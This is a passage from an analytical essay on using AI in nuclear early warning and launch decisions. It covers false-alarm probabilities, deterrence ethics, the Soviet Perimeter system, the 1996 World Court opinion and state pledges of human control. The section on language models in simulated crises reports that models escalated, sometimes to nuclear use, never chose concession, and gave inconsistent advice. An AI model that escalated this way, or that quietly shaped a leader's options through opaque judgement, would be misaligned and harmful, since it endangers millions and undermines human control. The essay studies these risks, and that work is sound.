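or about 9 per cent. A system that misses almost no attacks and gives a false alarm about once in 274 years would still be wrong about ten times out of eleven when it raised the alarm.

In a crisis the same alarm can mean something very different. The table changes only the chance of attack before the alarm, called the prior:

| Chance of attack that day | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
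|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 per cent |

Advisers have to estimate the prior probability of an attack, because satellites can't measure it. Their estimates depend on whether they think the enemy's leaders are desperate, believe an attack on them is imminent, or were bluffing when they made a recent threat. Two honest advisers could easily disagree by a factor of 100, in which case one would tell the president that the alarm was probably false and the other that it was almost certainly genuine.

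The crisis could also make false alarms more common, because each side may fly more aircraft, hold more exercises and interfere with the other's sensors. If this raised the false-alarm rate to 1 day in 1,000, only half of all alarms would be genuine, even with a prior of 1 in 1,000. Leaders who raised the prior for the crisis but kept the peacetime false-alarm rate would be far too confident. Even if an alarm were 99 per cent likely to be genuine, there would be a 1 per cent chance that launching would start a nuclear war by mistake.

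A separate sensor helps a great deal in telling genuine attacks from false alarms. Suppose a radar confirms 99.9 per cent of genuine attacks and wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 false alarms. If an alarm on an ordinary day has a 9 per cent chance of being genuine, the radar's confirmation raises that to 99 per cent. This is why the United States has long wanted its satellites and radars, which rely on different physical signals, to confirm each other. But if a single AI program interprets both, one fault in the program could produce both a false alarm and its false confirmation.

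Developers could build the prior into the software, perhaps by training it to adjust for international tension. The displayed probability would then include their political judgement, and a president could not tell what that judgement was if the program were opaque. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, doubts that an autonomous system which starts hostilities without human involvement can meet just war theory's requirement of a legitimate authority. A president who orders a launch herself formally meets that requirement, but if a hidden prior raises the probability from 9 to 99 per cent, the developers have made much of the decision for her.

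### Where would the data come from?

States often test missiles and launch satellites, so engineers can train a network on real engine plumes and check whether it detects new ones. A network that recognises launches may therefore be well tested. But there has never been a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers have no real example of one with which to test a program that infers what a launch is for.

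Programs that forecast conventional war have only slightly more examples to learn from than programs that forecast nuclear war. Deeks and colleagues point out that states have recognised relatively few armed attacks since 1945, and that the circumstances differ so much that one attack may reveal little about another. A state would also choose and label its own examples. If its officials regard a rival as aggressive, they may label the rival's ambiguous movements as preparations for attack, and the program will learn to classify similar movements the same way. Deeks and colleagues add that when one program's estimate becomes another's input, a small bias can grow at each step.

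Even the false-alarm rate in the invented example would be almost impossible to confirm. By the rule for testing without failures, engineers would need about 300,000 days without a false alarm, or roughly 820 years, to show with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms occur on no more than 1 day in 100,000. They can run simulated days much faster, but they can simulate only the causes of false alarms that they have thought of, and nobody had planned for the sunlight and clouds that caused the false alarm of September 1983. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends using data from actual conditions when the risks are especially high, but no such data exists for nuclear war.

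### Does AI buy time?

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it will interpret sensor data faster, giving leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that people may use up this time, and more, checking the output. High average accuracy does not show that a particular alarm is true. Neural networks also make strange errors that people would avoid. Officers may need several minutes to find out why an opaque system raised the alarm, if they can find out at all.

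Suppose software cuts the analysis of an alarm from five minutes to one. If officers then need six extra minutes to check the result, leaders have two minutes less to decide than before. If the check takes only one minute, they have three minutes more.

Amoroso and colleagues do not measure how long the checking would take, so their argument shows only that AI might save no time or might slow officers down. Officers already check alarms from existing systems, as they did in 1979, so only the additional checking counts against AI. A program that marked the supposed missile on the original satellite image might make checking quicker. The danger is greatest with a program that replaces the image with a probability, because officers who are short of time and inclined to trust the machine may skip the check, which will make the software appear to have saved time.

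An army could test whether the software gains crews any time by running experienced crews through simulated alarms, some of them false, with and without it. The army should record how long the crews take to reach a correct decision, not how quickly the first warning appears. Such a trial could not show how often the software would fail in a real crisis.

Even a very good program could save only some of the 30 minutes. A state that can reply from submarines gains much more time by deciding not to launch until a nuclear weapon has exploded. It then has hours or days to find out who attacked and consider its reply, and a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds can't lead it to launch.

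## May a nuclear threat or reply be left to a machine?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening terrible harm in return. It troubled moral philosophers long before anyone proposed letting a computer carry out the threat. A state that waits for a nuclear explosion before it retaliates can't start a war over a false alarm, but it has to convince its enemies that it would retaliate.

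### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Most uses of nuclear weapons would break the rules of war. A warhead fired at a city violates distinction, and one fired at a base beside a city would usually kill far more civilians than destroying the base could justify. Exceptions include a small weapon used against warships in mid-ocean. But a threat to sink ships would hardly deter a government that was ready to start a nuclear war, so deterrence has generally relied on threatening to destroy much of the enemy's society.

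In the 1960s the theologian Paul Ramsey tried to reconcile nuclear deterrence with just war theory. He argued that a state could deter its enemy while aiming only at military targets, because the enemy would still fear the civilian deaths that the state foresaw but did not intend. Walzer objects in *Just and Unjust Wars* that a state can't treat those deaths as incidental if its whole strategy depends on them.

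Walzer defends deterrence by appealing to what he calls supreme emergency. If a community is about to suffer a defeat that would destroy its whole way of life, he thinks its leaders may override the rule against attacking civilians. Britain was in this position in 1940 and 1941, when bombing German cities seemed the only way to stop a Nazi victory. In 1945 it could win without those raids, so they were no longer justified. Walzer argues that nuclear weapons have made supreme emergency permanent. He considers it immoral to threaten cities, but accepts the threat for now because its purpose is to prevent such attacks.

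John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez reject this defence in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They hold that nobody may intend to kill innocent people, whatever the benefit, and that a state that threatens cities intends to kill them if its enemy attacks. They conclude that Western governments should give up the threat at once, even if the Soviet Union keeps its weapons and comes to dominate them.

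Gregory Kavka described the underlying puzzle in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Suppose that only a sincere intention to retaliate can prevent a nuclear attack, and that this intention will very probably deter the attacker. If it fails, retaliation will kill millions of people and save nobody. Kavka argues that forming the intention could be right even though carrying it out would be wrong. This contradicts the common view that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong.

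A good leader may also be unable to form the intention, because she knows she would have no reason to act on it. Kavka later illustrated this with a billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a mildly poisonous liquid the next afternoon. The money arrives in the morning, whether or not the person then drinks. Most people would like to have the intention, but they know that when the afternoon comes, they will gain nothing by drinking.

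### What a machine changes

A machine solves the leader's practical problem. She doesn't have to intend to retaliate if she has switched on a device that will do so whatever she wants at the time. The only decision to judge is then the one to switch it on.

This makes the paradox easier for a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results. In an invented example, an attack would kill 50 million people and retaliation would kill another 50 million. If a human leader has an even chance of refusing to retaliate, the chance of an attack over ten years is 2 per cent. If a machine is certain to retaliate, the chance falls to 1 per cent. The expected deaths, in millions, are:

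H: 0.02 × (50 + 0.5 × 50) = 1.5

Machine: 0.01 × (50 + 50) = 1.0

The machine makes any war worse but saves half a million lives on average, because it makes war less likely. Suppose that the machine might also launch by mistake, which the human would never do, and that the enemy would reply. A false launch would then kill 100 million people, so a 0.5 per cent chance of one per decade would cancel the benefit. By the rule for testing without failures, engineers would need about 600 decades without a false launch to be 95 per cent confident that the chance per decade is below 0.5 per cent.

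An off switch that let a leader stop a mistaken launch would also let her stop a genuine retaliation, and after a real attack she would have strong reason to. Her enemy would know this, so the switch would bring back Kavka's paradox. The machine avoids the paradox only if nobody can stop it, even when it launches by mistake.

An unstoppable launch machine makes nuclear threats harder for a just war theorist to defend. Walzer can defend the threat partly because threatening is not yet killing, and a leader whose threat fails can still refuse to carry it out. A leader who switches on the machine has already done everything she will do to kill the civilians it threatens. She resembles someone who leaves a bomb in a market, set to explode if the city's mayor breaks a promise. She may sincerely hope that it never goes off, but the shoppers' lives depend on a mayor they can't control. By the time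 the machine launches, the deaths it causes can no longer prevent the emergency that was supposed to justify them.

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez condemn the intention to retaliate, so for them a machine mainly makes it harder to change one's mind. It could also weaken one of their replies to defenders of deterrence, who sometimes suggest that a leader could bluff by threatening retaliation while privately resolving never to order it. The three philosophers answer that submarine crews and others would still have to intend to fire. An automatic system would not need such crews, and a leader could secretly disconnect it. But citizens who supported the policy would still be endorsing mass killing, and the bluff would fail if an engineer revealed it.

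A Kantian objects that the threat uses civilians as hostages. Ramsey, who also condemned threats against cities, imagined a town that prevents road accidents by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Everyone drives carefully and no baby is hurt, yet the town has wronged the babies. It would still wrong them if a machine, rather than a person, tied them there.

Kantians need not object to every automatic threat. In *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985), Warren Quinn imagined devices that automatically punish people who violate others' rights. He thought people could be entitled to protect themselves with such devices, and used this to explain why punishment can be just. But his devices harm only wrongdoers, who could have avoided punishment by respecting others' rights. An automatic nuclear strike on an enemy's capital would also kill children, who could not have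 avoided it that way.

The formula of universal law raises another difficulty, since a state that automates its reply must be able to accept that others will do the same. If all nine nuclear-armed states had such machines, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false launch every year, the chance of at least one false launch in 50 years would be

1 − 0.999^450 ≈ 0.36

or about 36 per cent.

These moral objections apply equally to a machine with a simple, published rule. Opacity can also undermine the deterrence that the consequentialist hopes for, because a threat deters only if the enemy knows what to avoid. If nobody knows what would make a neural network launch, an enemy might trigger a launch with a missile test or cyberattack that it considered harmless. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat can work even when it "leaves something to chance", because an enemy may back down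 rather than let the danger grow. But the state making such a threat must also be able to reduce the danger once the enemy backs down, which it can't reliably do without knowing what the machine is responding to.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The closest known thing to such a machine is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the Dead Hand. Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* describes it with the help of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. Soviet leaders feared an American strike would kill them before they could order a reply, so Perimeter used command rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. In a test in November 1984, a command rocket successfully sent an order to a missile hundreds of kilometres away. The system went on duty early the next year.

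In Hoffman's account, the command rockets could launch only if the high command had activated the system in advance, communications with the leadership had failed, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A few duty officers in a deep bunker would then decide whether to launch. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version without those officers, but the leadership did not adopt it.

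The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. How it works today is secret. No public evidence establishes that it can launch by itself, as popular accounts often say, or that it uses machine learning.

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safeguard against haste. If Soviet leaders received an uncertain warning, they could activate the system and wait, knowing that a reply would follow even if they died. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it can hardly have done much to deter the United States. If Yarynich was right, its main benefit was that it made Soviet leaders less likely to launch on a false alarm. A state with missile submarines at sea can get much of this benefit without delegating the decision to launch.

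The duty officers would have faced Kavka's choice in its harshest form. Deterrence would already have failed, their leaders would probably be dead, and they would know almost nothing about the war. They might still have refused to retaliate, which is the strongest moral reason for having kept them there. Someone who wants retaliation to be certain might want to replace them for the same reason.

Two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States needed its own system of this kind. They feared that faster and stealthier missiles would leave a president too little time to decide, and proposed using AI to carry out responses chosen beforehand. Jack Shanahan, the general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea.

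### What the World Court held in 1996

The law restricts nuclear weapons more than people often suppose. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever lawful. The court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, which does not bind states.

In the crucial paragraph, 105(2)E, the International Court of Justice found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but that it "cannot conclude definitively" whether either would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the state's survival at stake. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* records that the judges split seven to seven and the president's casting vote decided the matter.

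The court left open whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, though some later accounts treat the second part as permission to do so. The court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, warned in a separate declaration against reading the opinion as accepting that such use might be legal. Three of the seven judges who voted against the paragraph did so because they thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in all circumstances. The UN Human Rights Committee later took a stricter view than the court.

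The court also held that a state may not threaten to use force in a way that would be unlawful. That seems to make most nuclear deterrence unlawful, but the court expressly declined to rule on deterrence as a policy.

Even if the law allowed a nuclear reply when a state's survival is at stake, which the court left undecided, an automatic reply would be hard to justify. Seismic sensors can detect an explosion, but they can't establish that the state's survival is at stake. That might depend on whether the enemy had fired one missile by accident or was offering a ceasefire. If the state has already been destroyed, it is also unclear whether a reply would defend anything.

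### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

States are more likely to ask AI for advice about a nuclear crisis than to let it launch weapons, and researchers have begun to study what language models would recommend. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

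Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The models played the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced what they would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population.

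Newspapers widely repeated the finding that the models went nuclear in 95 per cent of games, but the paper uses this figure for two counts. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the first count, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the second, as 20 games out of 21.

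Even the second count may overstate the number of games in which a model used a nuclear weapon. It includes every choice at or above a limited nuclear strike on Payne's scale, and two of the higher options are threats against cities, not strikes.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario where it was warned that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. The other two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes raising a nuclear action by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those games and several tactical strikes in the other.

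GPT-5.2 escalated much more often when the scenario set a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other two models. With one, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight. A model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure may therefore behave very differently in a nuclear crisis, where time is short.

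The rules encouraged aggression because the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. In several scenarios, the leaders were also told that backing down would be disastrous. Still, the rules do not fully explain why no model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. No humans played the same scenarios for comparison, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding firmly.

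Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games show how language models behave, not how humans would behave in a nuclear crisis. Wargames are useful because human players bring their own experience, fears and loyalties, and can explain their choices afterwards. Panda and Reddie suggest that the models escalate partly because they learned from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat. States also exaggerate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials mostly keep their doubts private. They admit that nobody can be sure why the models behave as they do.

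They are right that Payne's games can't predict what a president would do. But if her staff ask a model for advice, the model's tendencies matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) studied these tendencies in eight models without giving them a game to win. It used 151 scenarios written by experts, varied which country the model was advising, and asked every question five times.

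In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, and nearly all of GLM's were threats. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other, in 1.9 per cent. These nuclear rates are much lower than those in Payne's games, although the two experiments are too different to compare directly.

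The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation, though only the order of the options changed between attempts. An officer who asks such a model once might therefore give a president a recommendation that would have been different if the officer had asked again. Human advisers disagree too, but a president can hear them argue and ask what would change their minds. Staff who use a model should at least ask it several times and tell the president how much the answers varied.

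Jensen and colleagues stress that their questions have no agreed right answers. A model that never recommended nuclear threats would not necessarily be a good adviser.

### What states have promised

On 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain make a broader promise, quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), of human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having made some commitment of this kind.

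In that resolution, 80/23, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine states against.

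So at least four states voted against a text that resembles their own promises. The resolution's wording may help explain why. The American statement with China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution covers whole systems, including sensors and communications links that already depend heavily on automation. The resolution also describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is awkward for a government that relies on deterrence. Even with these objections, the states could have published the narrower promise that no machine will start a nuclear war. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session, so these states will have to return to it.

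None of these commitments has verification rules like those in an arms control treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but what a program does would be much harder to check, because an update could change it after they left. States could still make their promises more credible by stating publicly which decisions require a person and how many people must agree.

### A human decision on opaque advice

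Suppose a program rates an attack as 99 per cent certain and recommends one of three replies, and a president approves that reply two minutes later. She has kept the promise the United States made with China, at least literally, because a human decided to use the weapons. She would still have kept it if nobody could explain the rating, or if the program had discarded a fourth option, which was to wait.

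The French and British wording is more demanding because it covers actions that inform the decision. A program that chooses which sensor data reach the president, or which replies she considers, is critical to informing her. An officer who only forwards its output is involved but does not control the program in any useful sense. To control it, officers would need to be able to check the original data and add options the program left out.

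The resolution also demands human control and oversight, which could require this, but it does not define either term. A government could claim to comply because an engineer monitors the software, even if the president has no way to question its advice.

When an opaque network marks a possible missile on a satellite image, officers can check the result. They can't check a program's prediction that the enemy's leader will back down if threatened, so the president should give it very little weight unless someone can supply reasons for it.

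A leader who waits for a nuclear explosion before replying has less excuse for relying on unexplained advice, because she has time to question it. But even if she takes that time and understands all the evidence, the commitments on human control would all permit her to order the destruction of a city, because they don't cover which orders are acceptable.
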